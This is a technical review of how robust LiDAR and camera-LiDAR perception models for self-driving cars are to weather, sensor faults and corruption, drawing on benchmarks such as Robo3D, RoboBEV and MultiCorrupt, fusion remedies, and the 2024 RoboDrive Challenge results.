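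Crosstalk hurts segmentation more than detection. A detector can still find a car when a few of its points are out of place, but a segmentation model has to classify each point. The segmentation scores leave out the false points that fog, snow and crosstalk create. A segmentation model is therefore not penalized for labeling a snowflake as a pedestrian, while a detector that draws a box around snowflakes gets a false positive.

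Robo3D concludes that the sensor used for training affects which corruptions a model can handle. Some of the differences between datasets, however, come from how severe the tests are. The smaller MinkUNet keeps 93% of its score under crosstalk on SemanticKITTI and 35% on nuScenes, but the nuScenes test moves a share of the points that is five to twelve times as large. Motion blur is better evidence for the conclusion, because detectors lose more on KITTI than on nuScenes even though KITTI's offsets are only 4 to 10 centimetres. KITTI's stricter rule for matching boxes may explain part of that gap, though.

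Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, had already tested eight detectors on KITTI with 25 corruptions at five severities. Snow was the most damaging, lowering average precision on cars by a mean of 45.6 points, but fog lowered it by only 1.9 points. In Robo3D, fog reduces KITTI detectors' scores by 24%, nearly as much as snow. Both teams used the same published fog simulator, so the difference probably comes from how thick they made the fog, and perhaps from Li and colleagues' focus on cars. Li and colleagues' rain results also look like an artifact of the simulation. The loss stays at about 26 points from the lightest rain to the heaviest, possibly because many KITTI points have a recorded intensity of zero.

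Slanting or bending the cars' shapes lowered scores by 35 to 40 points in the same tests. Robo3D has no equivalent test, although unusual vehicles are common on real roads.

### Whether clean rank predicts corrupted rank

Detectors that score higher on clean data mostly rank higher on robustness too. On Waymo, ranking the five detectors by clean score or by mCE gives the same order, and on KITTI and nuScenes only one neighbouring pair changes places. The gaps shrink under corruption, though. On nuScenes, the best detector's lead over the worst falls from 7.0 NDS points to 4.4. Li and colleagues found that more accurate voxel-based detectors tended to lose more points under corruption, but the four detectors with the best clean scores in their study still had the four best average scores on corrupted data.

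Segmentation models that score low on clean data tend to score low on corrupted data, but a high clean score does not guarantee a high corrupted one. WaffleIron has the highest clean score on SemanticKITTI, 66.0% mIoU, but ranks 14th of 22 on mCE. Its main weakness is crosstalk, which lowers its score to 22.5% even though no more than 1% of the points have moved. KPConv ranks 13th on clean data but second on mCE.

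Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment*, also call clean accuracy a poor predictor of readiness for use. Their corruption scores for older models are almost identical to the 2023 figures, so they add little independent evidence on those models. They also include newer models, such as HARP-NeXt, which has the best clean score in their nuScenes comparison (77.1%) but an mCE of 105.7, worse than the reference model's.

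FRNet had the best clean score on SemanticKITTI with the original classes. But when the classes were regrouped by their importance for driving safety, it scored only 55.6% on the group of people and riders, compared with 83.5% for MinkUNet. An average over classes can hide a weakness like this even on clean data.

### Points, voxels, pillars and range images

A network can organise a point cloud in several ways, each with different weaknesses. Point-based models such as KPConv compare each point with its neighbours. Voxel models such as MinkUNet sort the points into small cubes, and pillar models sort them into vertical columns. Range-image models unroll the sweep into a picture with one row per beam and one column per direction, where each pixel stores a distance, so that image networks can process it quickly.

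Range-image models lose the most accuracy when beams disappear, because whole rows of the image go blank and break up the patterns the network has learned across neighbouring rows. In the cross-sensor test on nuScenes, the range-image models FIDNet and CENet keep about a third of their clean scores, while the other ten models keep 55–69%.

The cross-sensor test removes some points but leaves the rest in place, so point-based models can still recognise many shapes from neighbours that are farther apart. On SemanticKITTI, these models keep 83–87% of their scores in this test, compared with 73–74% for MinkUNet. Motion blur is much harder for them because it distorts the shapes, and the point-based models KPConv and PIDS keep only 35–41% of their scores.

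A voxel stays occupied as long as one of its points remains, and sorting points into cells also hides small position errors. But a distant pedestrian may have only one point per cell, so thinning the points can remove whole parts of the body. Pillars are taller and empty less easily, but they merge details at different heights. Their results in the cross-sensor test are mixed. On nuScenes, the two pillar detectors score highest of the five, though they have the lowest clean scores. On KITTI, PointPillars does worst, with 37.5 mAP against 54.7 for the point-based PointRCNN.

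Robo3D concludes that models that use voxels, alone or combined with points, are clearly the most robust. Li and colleagues agree that voxels hold up better than raw points under most corruptions. In Robo3D, however, the point-based PointRCNN keeps a larger share of its score than any other KITTI detector. Range images also have advantages on nuScenes, where CENet, a range-image model, keeps 84% of its score in snow and 83% under crosstalk, compared with 53% and 35% for the smaller MinkUNet. The best choice seems to depend on the sensor and on which faults are most likely.

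A test with real sensors is further evidence against using range images when the number of beams changes. Abou Haidar and colleagues trained models on nuScenes or SemanticKITTI and tested them on ParisLuco3D, a dataset recorded in Paris with the same 32-beam LiDAR as nuScenes.

| Model | Representation | mIoU in Paris, trained on nuScenes (same LiDAR) | mIoU in Paris, trained on SemanticKITTI (64 beams) |
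|---|---|---|---|
| MinkUNet | Voxels | 32.5% | 33.3% |
| CENet | Range image | 31.6% | 2.9% |
| FRNet | Range image with point features | 28.5% | 3.4% |

All three models do badly in a new city, but only the range-image models collapse when the LiDAR changes too. The two training sets use different classes, so the columns are only roughly comparable, but that difference can't explain why the range-image models score near 3% when MinkUNet reaches 33%.

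Voxel size also affects robustness. In Robo3D, segmentation models cope better with motion blur when voxels are large, because a displaced point is more likely to stay in its original voxel. Small voxels work better in fog, snow and crosstalk because they keep false points apart from real ones. Detectors do better with small voxels under every corruption. *NUC-Net* (2025) reports that making the voxels of the segmentation model Cylinder3D four times coarser in the direction away from the sensor raised its mCE from 103.3 to 115.8. Using voxels of varying length at the same coarse resolution lowered it to 99.9.

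### Density-insensitive training

The Robo3D team's remedy teaches a model to give similar answers for dense and sparse versions of the same scene. It also varies the voxel size slightly during training, so that the model doesn't depend on one exact grid. The training works as follows:

1. Make two copies of an already trained model, a teacher and a student.
2. Give the teacher a full point cloud, and give the student the same cloud with 40% or 60% of its points randomly removed.
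3. Train both copies on the correct labels for the points they receive.
4. Fill in the student's predictions for the missing points by interpolation, and penalise differences from the teacher's predictions. This trains the student to complete a sparse scene.
5. Reduce the teacher's predictions to the points that the student received, and penalise differences there too.

The total loss adds these parts together:

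L = L(full) + L(partial) + α₁ × L(completion) + α₂ × L(agreement)

The last two terms are squared differences, with weights α₁ = 50 and α₂ = 100. For detection, the method compares top-down feature maps instead of predictions for each point. The extra training takes six passes through the data.

| MinkUNet on SemanticKITTI | mCE, ordinary training | mCE, training on mixed scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the remedy | 100.0 | 86.0 |
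| With varying voxel sizes | 97.4 | 84.5 |
| With completion as well | 96.4 | 83.8 |
| With agreement as well (full method) | 96.1 | 83.2 |

The right-hand column starts from a model trained on scenes that combine parts of different scans. This mixing lowers mCE by 14 points, far more than the remedy itself, and raises the clean score from 62.8% to 69.2%. The full method then lowers clean accuracy by about one point. On Waymo, it lowers the mCE of the detector CenterPoint by only about one point.

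With ordinary training, the method cuts the error by about 14% both under motion blur and in the cross-sensor test, but raises it by 4% in fog and 6% in snow. Removing random points resembles the cross-sensor test, which also deletes half the points, so the gain there comes partly from training on a similar change to the data.

Cleaning up the data before detection can make detection worse. When Li and colleagues deleted LiDAR points that lay unusually far from their neighbours, the average loss on cars rose from 11.0 to 13.6 points. It rose even in snow, where stray points are part of the problem.

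### Results from 2025 and 2026

The 2023 scores are now mainly useful as history. The newer results below are all for segmentation.

| Model | Year of result | mCE, nuScenes | mCE, SemanticKITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFNet, in *Robo3D* | 2023 | 92.6 | 108.7 |
| SPVCNN-34, in *Robo3D* | 2023 | 97.5 | 99.2 |
| MinkUNet with mixing and the remedy, in *Robo3D* | 2023 | – | 83.2 |
| *NUC-Net* | 2025 | – | 99.9 |
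| FRNet, tested by Abou Haidar and colleagues | 2026 | 103.7 | 99.5 |
| VaViT-B | 2026 | 82.1 | 92.8 |

*VaViT* (Puy, Samet and colleagues, 2026) achieved the best nuScenes score by a wide margin. The model groups points into pillars half a metre wide and processes them with a standard transformer, a network that can relate every part of the scene to every other part. Its training also used mixtures of three scans. Mixing scenes helped MinkUNet so much that it may explain part of VaViT's lead, rather than the new architecture alone.

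Puy and colleagues report the lowest mCE on SemanticKITTI among the models they compare, but they leave out the MinkUNet trained with mixing and the remedy, whose 2023 mCE is almost ten points lower. Motion blur is still a serious problem for VaViT-B, which keeps only 36% of its SemanticKITTI score under that corruption, while one version of Cylinder3D kept 96% in 2023.

How fast these models run limits which ones a vehicle can use. Abou Haidar and colleagues timed several on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer made for robots and vehicles. To keep up with the LiDAR, a model has to process 20 sweeps per second on nuScenes and 10 on SemanticKITTI. The highest speeds were 14.1 and 9.2 sweeps per second, respectively, and FRNet processed only 2.5 per second on SemanticKITTI.

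## Camera-LiDAR fusion when one sensor degrades or fails

Many self-driving cars carry both cameras and LiDAR, so each sensor could in principle back up the other. LiDAR works in the dark, and cameras keep working when the LiDAR loses power. But the detector must be able to use whichever sensor still works, and most fusion detectors are trained only on recordings in which both sensors work.

### How a fault in one sensor spreads

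BEVFusion is the usual baseline in this research. Two separate detectors share that name, and the results below are for the one from MIT. It combines the sensors in four steps:

1. An image network extracts features from the six camera images and places them on a top-down map.
2. A voxel network turns the point cloud into a second top-down map with the same grid.
3. The detector stacks the two maps, so that each cell holds a list of camera features and a list of LiDAR features.
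4. A convolutional network mixes the two lists, and a detection head looks for objects in the result.

For one cell and one layer, and ignoring neighbouring cells, the mixing amounts to

fused features = W_C × F_C + W_L × F_L + b

where F_C and F_L are the camera and LiDAR features, and W_C, W_L and b stay fixed once training ends. The LiDAR features therefore get the same weights whether or not the LiDAR works. If it fails, the second term takes on values that the later layers never met in training. They then misread the sum, even though the camera term is as good as before.

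*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) describes this as contamination of the shared map. A second cause, according to the paper, is that LiDAR gives such precise positions that the network comes to rely on it during training and never learns to detect objects from the camera features alone.

Other designs, such as the detector TransFusion, pick candidate objects from the LiDAR point cloud alone and use the images afterwards (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *MultiCorrupt*). A car with no laser points on it may therefore never become a candidate, even if it is clearly visible in the image.

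### RoboBEV's test of BEVFusion

Xie and colleagues tested how fusion detectors perform when one sensor fails. To simulate camera failure, they set every pixel to zero. Removing all the LiDAR points reduced NDS to zero for every model, so they instead kept only the points in a 90-degree sector in front of the car.

| BEVFusion version and input | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on cameras alone | 0.3556 | 0.4122 |
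| Trained and tested on LiDAR alone | 0.6468 | 0.6927 |
| Fusion, both sensors working | 0.6852 | 0.7138 |
| Fusion, cameras black | 0.6247 | 0.6802 |
| Fusion, LiDAR cut to the front sector | 0.0789 | 0.3340 |

The cameras do not make up for the missing LiDAR data here. A camera-only detector reaches 0.3556 mAP, but the fusion model scores less than a quarter of that with the same images and part of the LiDAR data. TransFusion does even worse, falling from 0.6453 to 0.0343.

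LiDAR comes much closer to being a backup for the cameras, although the fusion model with black images still scores slightly below a detector that never had cameras. (The paper prints an NDS drop of 0.0605 for camera loss, which is the drop in mAP. The NDS scores differ by only 0.0336.)

Xie and colleagues also degraded the images while leaving the LiDAR intact. They left out fog and snow, which would affect both sensors. Under most of the other corruptions, BEVFusion stayed a little above the LiDAR-only score, with an NDS of 0.7044 under colour quantisation and 0.6963 under camera crashes. In the dark it scored 0.6787, below LiDAR alone and about the same as with black images. The camera-only version keeps only a quarter of its score in the dark. The camera features are therefore nearly useless, but the fusion network still uses them.

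### Broader tests of fusion

Yu and colleagues (2023) built nuScenes-R to test robustness to seven kinds of LiDAR and camera faults, including missing images and sensors that are misaligned in time or position. Their toolkit alters the data as a model loads it. According to Beemelmanns and colleagues, this makes the toolkit hard to use with many detectors.

Zhang and colleagues ran five of the nuScenes-R failures and found, as RoboBEV did, that fusion detectors depend more on LiDAR than on cameras. BEVFusion, DeepInteraction and SparseFusion scored 67 to 71 mAP on clean data. All three scored 0.0 with the LiDAR off, but 56 to 60 with all six cameras off. Partial LiDAR faults also lowered their scores, to 41 to 48 with four of the 32 beams left and to 20 to 24 when the LiDAR covered only the front 120 degrees.

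Dong and colleagues' suite of 27 corruptions covers a wider range of faults, including weather and motion. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) reprints earlier results for 21 of them. In these results, BEVFusion loses an average of 10% of its mAP, compared with 16% for the LiDAR detector CenterPoint and 46% for the camera detector DETR3D.

BEVFusion's average makes fusion look more robust than it is, because it includes camera noise that barely affects the model. In fog, which affects both sensors, BEVFusion loses 14.4 points and CenterPoint loses 15.5. When the LiDAR's field of view shrinks, BEVFusion falls from 68.5 to 27.2 mAP, so the cameras do little to make up for the missing LiDAR data.

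*MultiCorrupt* tests five fusion detectors under ten corruptions, each at three severities. Half of the corruptions affect both sensors, and Beemelmanns and colleagues tried to keep these consistent between camera and LiDAR, for example by deriving the image fog from the LiDAR fog settings.

| Corruption | Sensors affected | Settings (three levels) | Average share of clean NDS kept | Lowest to highest |
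|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer beams | LiDAR | 16, 8 or 4 of 32 beams left | 69% | 63–79% |
| Spatial misalignment | Both | 1°, 2° or 3°, in 20%, 40% or 60% of the data | 73% | 69–81% |
| Fog | Both | Visibility of 300, 150 or 50 m | 73% | 58–81% |
| Temporal misalignment | Both | Frames freeze with probability 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 | 77% | 74–79% |
| Snow | Both | 5, 35 or 70 mm per hour | 78% | 75–83% |
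| Motion blur | Both | Three strengths of jitter | 84% | 83–87% |
| Fewer points | LiDAR | 70%, 80% or 90% of points deleted | 88% | 85–93% |
| Missing cameras | Cameras | Images drop out with probability 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 | 95% | 84–99% |
| Darkness | Cameras | Three levels of low-light noise | 96% | 93–99% |
| Brightness | Cameras | Adds 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7 to the brightness value | 97% | 94–99% |

Misalignment between the camera and LiDAR does more harm than randomly deleting most of the laser points. A 3° rotation shifts the apparent position of a car 40 metres away by about 2 metres, so its camera and LiDAR features land in different cells of the map. Both sensors work perfectly in this test, and the misalignment would not affect a LiDAR-only detector.

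CMT was the most robust of the five detectors, keeping 86.5% of its clean NDS on average. It represents each sensor's features as separate tokens with 3D positions, and one sensor's input was sometimes removed during training. SparseFusion, which runs a separate detection branch for each sensor and merges them late, came second with 83.4%. DeepInteraction exchanges information between the sensors early and repeatedly. It kept 79.5% on average and 58% in fog.

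These results suggest that processing camera and LiDAR data separately for longer helps, but the five detectors differ in too many other ways to prove it. CMT's training, for example, may matter as much as its design. Beemelmanns and colleagues also argue that BEVFusion is especially sensitive to spatial misalignment because it uses camera geometry early, yet TransFusion lost an even larger share of its score in the misalignment test.

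### Bad weather hits both sensors

Cameras and LiDAR back each other up best when they fail independently, but bad weather degrades both at once. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) applied heavy corruptions to the LiDAR, to the cameras and then to both. The table shows BEVFusion's loss in mAP points under each condition, from a clean score of 68.5.

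| Corruption | LiDAR only | Cameras only | Both | Sum of the separate losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 5.2 | 2.6 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Snow | 3.7 | 5.5 | 12.1 | 9.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.9 | 4.3 | 17.7 | 15.2 |

In all three cases, degrading both sensors at once causes a larger loss than the sum of the losses from degrading each alone. Each sensor compensates for some of the other's errors, but only while it works properly. Tests that degrade one sensor at a time therefore underestimate the effect of bad weather, which can degrade both.

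In very bad conditions, fusion can do worse than LiDAR alone. At the second-heaviest snow level tested by Zhang and colleagues, BEVFusion scored 7.0 mAP and the LiDAR-only CenterPoint scored 11.9, although BEVFusion leads by more than ten points on clean data.

### Training with a missing sensor

The simplest remedy is modality dropout, which randomly removes one sensor's data during training so that the network has to learn to work with the other. CMT was trained with both sensors for half the samples, cameras alone for a quarter and LiDAR alone for a quarter.

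Dropout does not always work well by itself. When Zhang and colleagues trained BEVFusion with it, mAP without LiDAR rose from 0.0 to 12.1, but mAP on clean data fell from 66.9 to 56.1. Even mAP without cameras fell, from 56.2 to 44.1.

In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) got a much better result from a similar idea. They took a trained BEVFusion model, froze the networks that process each sensor's data, and trained the rest on three versions of every sample: both sensors, LiDAR only and cameras only. The detector averages the two sensors' maps when both are available, and passes the map on unchanged when there is only one.

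| Available sensors | SB-BEVFusion, mAP | BEVFusion, mAP | UniBEV, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.674 | 0.669 | 0.642 |
| LiDAR only | 0.645 | 0.564 | 0.582 |
| Cameras only | 0.200 | 0.011 | 0.350 |

When both sensors work, SB-BEVFusion performs about as well as BEVFusion, with a slightly higher mAP and a slightly lower NDS (0.697 against 0.703). Dropout therefore need not cause the large loss that Zhang and colleagues saw. The starting point, the frozen networks and the averaging may all contribute to the difference between the two results.

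There is still a trade-off between accuracy with both sensors and accuracy when one fails. UniBEV, which builds its camera and LiDAR maps in the same way, has by far the best score with cameras alone but the worst with both sensors. A detector that is more accurate with both sensors may be the better choice for a car whose LiDAR hardly ever fails. But if the car has to pull over using only its cameras, the difference between camera-only scores of 0.20 and 0.35 matters more than three points of mAP with both sensors.

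Essl and colleagues also tested five of the *MultiCorrupt* corruptions and found much smaller gains, so training with absent sensors did little to help the network handle bad data. SB-BEVFusion kept 76.8% of its clean NDS, compared with 76.6% for UniBEV and 74.9% for BEVFusion.

### Separate experts and a router

A more elaborate approach gives the detector several specialised subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sets how much each one contributes. In MoME (Park et al., 2025), the router sends each candidate object to a camera expert, a LiDAR expert or a joint one.

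Zhang and colleagues designed Grace-BEV as an add-on for BEVFusion and similar detectors. Both of its experts make a top-down map from the camera images. Expert A uses LiDAR measurements to place the image features, which is more accurate, while Expert B uses the images alone. The router looks at summary statistics of the LiDAR features and computes a number α between 0 and 1:

camera map = α × map from Expert A + (1 − α) × map from Expert B

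A second module then sets a weight for every feature in every cell before the camera and LiDAR maps merge. During training, Expert B first learns to work without LiDAR, then the router and the weighting module learn while the experts stay frozen, and finally everything trains together. Training the whole system in a single stage gave 41.6 mAP on clean data, compared with 68.3 for the staged version.

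The next table gives mAP on some of the nuScenes-R failures, as reported by Zhang and colleagues.

| Detector | Clean | 4 of 32 LiDAR beams | LiDAR sees front 120° | LiDAR lost | Cameras lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 41.2 | 20.2 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| BEVFusion with dropout | 56.1 | 18.1 | 11.8 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| BEVFusion with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 46.9 | 41.1 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| CMT | 69.7 | 52.4 | 41.7 | 37.8 | 61.0 |
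| MoME | 70.3 | 53.4 | 48.6 | 40.6 | 61.4 |

Grace-BEV improves every score and adds only 0.05 milliseconds to BEVFusion's running time of about 41 milliseconds. CMT and MoME have better fallbacks when the LiDAR fails but are about twice as large.

Grace-BEV relies on Expert B when the LiDAR fails. Without LiDAR, the finished detector scored 0.0 when Zhang and colleagues forced it to use only Expert A, because that expert cannot place the image features. It scored 31.6 with only Expert B and 32.8 with the learned router. The camera-only detector from the first stage of training scored 32.6, so Grace-BEV performs about as well without LiDAR as a detector that uses only cameras.

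When the LiDAR is lost, the router's average α falls from 0.81 on clean data to 0.49, so it doesn't switch fully to Expert B. It also applies one α to the whole scene, so it can't favour Expert B only on the side of the car where dirt blocks the LiDAR.

Ding and colleagues trained a network with three experts on clean data only. The network separates the features that cameras and LiDAR share, such as an object's position and size, from those that only one sensor provides. The shared features change less under corruption, and the experts combine them with the sensor-specific ones. This raised BEVFusion's mAP from 11.3 to 22.8 with a single LiDAR beam, and from 58.9 to 63.9 in fog that affected both sensors.

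### Repairing features before fusion

Retraining a whole detector is expensive, and a company may not want to change one that it has already tested. Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Before You Fuse*, keep the detector frozen and insert small networks that correct each sensor's features just before fusion. For camera features C, the correction is

C′ = C + γ × R(C)

where R is the repair network and γ is a set of learned scales. All the scales start at zero, so the detector's output is unchanged at first. Training on artificially corrupted data then adjusts only the repair networks. For LiDAR, the method builds several alternative versions of the features and mixes in their differences from the original, separately at each location.

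On KITTI-C, the KITTI counterpart of the suite by Dong and colleagues, the Focals Conv-F detector's average precision on cars rose from 73.7 to 77.0 across 20 corruptions, with no loss on clean data. In snow, it rose from 34.6 to 54.7.

The gains were smaller for MoME on nuScenes, where the average over 21 corruptions rose from 62.2 to 63.2 mAP and only 11 of the 21 scores improved. The score on clean data fell by half a point. MoME was already trained to cope with failures, which may have left less room for improvement.

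### Weighting each part of the map

MambaFusion decides how far to trust each sensor separately for every cell of the map. A small network computes a gate g between 0 and 1 from clues such as the density of laser points, the distance from the car and the agreement between camera views. The detector also estimates the variance, or uncertainty, of each sensor's features. It then combines them as

fused = [ g × F_C / σ_C² + (1 − g) × F_L / σ_L² ] / [ g / σ_C² + (1 − g) / σ_L² ]

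where σ_C² and σ_L² are the two variances. If g is one half and the camera's variance is four times the LiDAR's, the camera features get one fifth of the weight.

MambaFusion is named after Mamba, a type of state-space model. Such a model reads a sequence step by step and updates a compact memory, so its computation grows in proportion to the sequence's length, much more slowly than a standard transformer's. MambaFusion uses this design to process the point cloud and eight successive camera frames.

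On Dong and colleagues' corruption suite, MambaFusion averages 68.5 mAP, down from 74.9 on clean data. RoboFusion, an earlier detector that uses image features from the Segment Anything Model, averages 63.9, down from 69.9. The relative losses are almost identical, at 8.55% and 8.58%, so MambaFusion's lead under corruption reflects its higher clean accuracy. RoboFusion is slightly better in snow and fog, though, which degrade both sensors.

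Narayanan and colleagues separately tested the module that corrects misalignment. When they shifted the cameras by 1° and 10 centimetres, the detector lost 3.2 NDS points with the module and 5.3 without it. They did not run a similar test for the state-space blocks, so the blocks may help more with accuracy and speed than with robustness.

With the LiDAR off, MambaFusion keeps 67.3% of its mAP, or about 50 points, compared with 41 for MoME. MambaFusion's training included dropout, and its longer image history may also help. Its remaining NDS of about 0.62 would put it slightly ahead of RoPETR, a specialised camera-only detector. Grace-BEV, by comparison, only matched its own camera-only version.

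### Missing data and wrong data

Missing data are usually easy to notice because the images are black or the point cloud is empty. No correction can recover the lost measurements, so the detector needs a path that works with the other sensor alone. Dropout and separate experts can provide one, unlike repair. For example, the repair method of Thai and colleagues raised MoME's mAP by 2.3 points when the LiDAR had a limited view, but lowered it by 0.3 points when the LiDAR was gone.

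Wrong data are harder to detect than missing data. A point cloud with crosstalk still has the usual format and about the usual number of points, but some of the points are in the wrong place. SB-BEVFusion's rule of passing on one map if the other is absent doesn't help, because both maps are present. The detector has to estimate how reliable the data are and reduce their weight or correct them.

A detector that handles missing data well can still do badly under LiDAR crosstalk. MoME is among the best detectors on nuScenes-R, which tests mainly missing data. But when Thai and colleagues ran it on crosstalk, its mAP fell from 71.2 to 10.8, and repair raised it only to 16.3. They don't explain the drop. In the published results for the same suite, BEVFusion scores 67.3 under crosstalk, although that figure averages five severities and MoME's comes from one.

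When the camera and LiDAR are misaligned, it is better to estimate the shift between them and undo it, as MambaFusion tries to do. Each sensor's data are still correct on their own, so replacing or down-weighting one sensor throws away good information.

### Cameras with radar

Some cars combine cameras with radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves. Radar works in fog and darkness but returns far fewer points than LiDAR. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two object detectors and three depth models on nuScenes, altering one sensor at a time. The alterations, which the paper calls attacks, are general distortions such as blur and an extra lens in front of the camera, and none is tailored to a particular network.

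Moderate changes to the images caused severe losses in both tasks, while changes to the radar data had smaller effects, especially on object detection. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' heavy use of detailed camera features and their filtering of radar points. The smaller effects of bad radar data may therefore mean only that the models make little use of radar. If so, radar is a poor backup in these models for the same reason that cameras are a poor backup in BEVFusion.

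### Why the results don't add up to one ranking

The same detector can score very differently under faults with similar names. When the LiDAR covers only the front 90 degrees, BEVFusion scores 7.9 mAP in the test by Xie and colleagues and 16.4 in the one by Ding and colleagues. In snow, BEVFusion averages 62.8 over five severities in the published results for nuScenes-C, the suite by Dong and colleagues, but 28.8 over five severities in a weather test by Zhang and colleagues that is also called nuScenes-C. When half the objects return no laser echoes, SparseFusion scores 41.1 according to Zhang and colleagues and 65.2 according to Thai and colleagues, although its scores on clean data are nearly the same in both papers.

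These gaps are larger than the gains from most remedies. They can come from how severe the faults are, how the simulation removes points, or whether the baseline was retrained, and the papers seldom give enough detail to tell which.

RoboDistill, the detector in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, has an image network pre-trained on all 27 corruption types in the suite later used to test it. Its scores therefore can't be ranked fairly against those of a detector trained only on clean data. Comparisons are most reliable when one team tests the same detector with and without a remedy on identical faults.

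## The RoboDrive Challenge of 2024

Competition results can be easier to compare than results from separate papers because the organisers choose the test data, metric and baseline model, and a server scores every team's predictions in the same way. Teams also have more reason to tune their own methods than researchers have to tune the rival models in their papers.

The RoboDrive Challenge tested the robustness of driving perception models in early 2024 and ended that May at ICRA, a large robotics conference. *The RoboDrive Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that 140 teams from 93 institutes in 11 countries registered and made nearly 1,000 submissions. The organisers, some of whom had led the work on RoboBEV and Robo3D, based the tests on those benchmarks and on RoboDepth, a similar benchmark for depth estimation.

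### Rules and tests

Teams could train only on the nuScenes training data. The RoboDrive rules also banned training on the tested corruptions and sensor failures, "including any atomic operation" in them. For example, if the test's snow corruption contained blurred flakes, teams could not blur their training images. Hendrycks and Dietterich had only asked researchers to keep test corruptions out of training, but RoboDrive's organisers made this a condition of entry and required each team to submit its code for a manual check.

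Several winners started from networks that others had pre-trained on large image collections or for depth estimation, so the organisers evidently did not apply the rule on extra data to pre-training.

Teams tested ideas on one test set from January to March and competed on a second in April. They downloaded the corrupted images, ran their models themselves and uploaded the predictions.

Four of the five tracks used only cameras and tested models on 18 types of corruption. Fifteen are the types in ImageNet-C, which include fog, frost, several kinds of blur and noise, and JPEG compression. The organisers added low light, reduced colour depth and ISO noise (the grain a camera produces at high sensitivity). The fifth track tested camera-LiDAR fusion with three LiDAR failures: missing points, missing beams and a restricted viewing angle. The contest website also lists lost camera frames and lost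 camera views for this track.

### Results against the baselines

The scores below come from the second phase, and all are percentages.

| Track | Score | Baseline | Winner | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection from cameras | NDS | 22.8 (BEVFormer) | 52.1 (DeepVision) | 50.2 | 49.0 |
| Map segmentation | mIoU | 15.7 (BEVerse) | 48.8 (SafeDrive-SSR) | 34.5 | 29.8 |
| Occupancy prediction | mIoU | 8.7 (SurroundOcc) | 22.3 (ViewFormer) | 10.3 | 8.9 |
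| Depth estimation | Average relative error (lower is better) | 30.4 (SurroundDepth) | 18.7 (HIT-AIIA) | 20.5 | 26.4 |
| Detection from cameras and LiDAR | NDS | 39.1 (BEVFusion) | 49.7 (safedrive-promax) | 48.2 | 46.6 |

Kong and colleagues describe the rise in camera detection from the baseline's 22.8 to the winner's 52.1 as a 56% relative improvement. They seem to have divided the 29.3-point gain by the winner's score. Dividing by the baseline's score, as is usual, gives about 129%.

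A second set of baseline scores has BEVFormer at 31.24 NDS instead of 22.8. These scores probably come from the first phase, whose test set seems to have been easier for detectors. A low-resolution version of the winning detector scored 57.9 in the first phase, more than the full version scored in the second. A gain quoted from this contest may therefore be misleading unless both scores come from the same phase.

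In the occupancy prediction track, the second- and third-place teams both started from the baseline model and improved on it only slightly, while ViewFormer used a different architecture. The results are therefore good evidence for ViewFormer, but we can learn little from them about which techniques make occupancy prediction robust.

In the fusion track, the winner nearly doubled the baseline's mAP, from 21.6% to 39.5%, while NDS rose by only about a quarter. Its average position error on the objects it found was 0.54 metres, compared with 0.44 for the baseline, possibly because it found more objects with few or no laser points on them and had to place them mainly from the images. The published results give each team one overall score for this track, so they don't show which LiDAR failures the winner handled best.

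### How the winning detector works

In *TSMA-BEV*, Cao, Lu and Chen (2024) built the winning camera detector on SOLOFusion, which had the lowest mCE in RoboBEV. They gave it a VoVNet backbone pre-trained on depth estimation, input images of 1408 × 512 pixels, and a top-down map with cells half as wide as usual. They also used two kinds of data augmentation, altering the training images so that the model learned from more varied data.

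The first, AugFFT, uses the fast Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies hold broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies hold edges and fine texture. Each wave has an amplitude, or strength. The method works as follows:

1. Transform the image into waves.
2. Change the amplitudes in one of four ways. The options are to cap the strongest at 70–100% of the maximum, to clip the weakest at about 0.01% of the maximum, to multiply the low frequencies by 0.1 to 0.5, or to multiply the high frequencies by 1.6 to 2.0. A random cut-off separates low from high.
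3. Transform the result back into an image.

Objects stay where they were, but the image can look unusually flat or harsh. Cao and colleagues wanted unfamiliar-looking images that did not imitate any of the 18 corruptions, so they left out all blurring and noise. They kept two ordinary operations: equalising, which spreads out the brightness values, and solarising, which inverts bright pixels. But weakening the low frequencies comes close to one of the 18 corruptions, low contrast, because it also reduces the contrast between large areas.

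SeqMixAug, the other addition, keeps the alterations consistent over time:

1. Split the 700 training scenes into 1,400 short sequences.
2. For each sequence, draw up to three of the six operations and apply them with the same settings to every frame.
3. Leave some of the sequences with only the usual flips, crops and rotations, so that the model does not specialise in altered images.
4. Once the model has trained on all the sequences, draw new operations.

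Consistency across frames matters because SOLOFusion compares the current images with many earlier ones. If each frame had its own random alteration, successive images would differ for reasons unrelated to movement.

The team's own test fits this explanation:

| Version | NDS | mAP | Heading error (radians) | Speed error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without either addition | 50.3 | 45.5 | 0.481 | 0.467 |
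| With AugFFT | 51.2 | 47.4 | 0.480 | 0.487 |
| With AugFFT and SeqMixAug | 52.1 | 47.2 | 0.407 | 0.470 |

AugFFT helps the detector find objects but makes its speed estimates slightly worse. Making the alterations consistent reverses most of that loss and clearly improves its heading estimates. The effects are small, though, and Cao and colleagues report only one score for each version.

Without the two additions, the winning detector scored 50.3, about the same as the runner-up's finished detector. The winner beat BEVFormer by 29.3 points, of which 27.5 came from a stronger starting model and 1.8 from the two additions that gave the entry its name.

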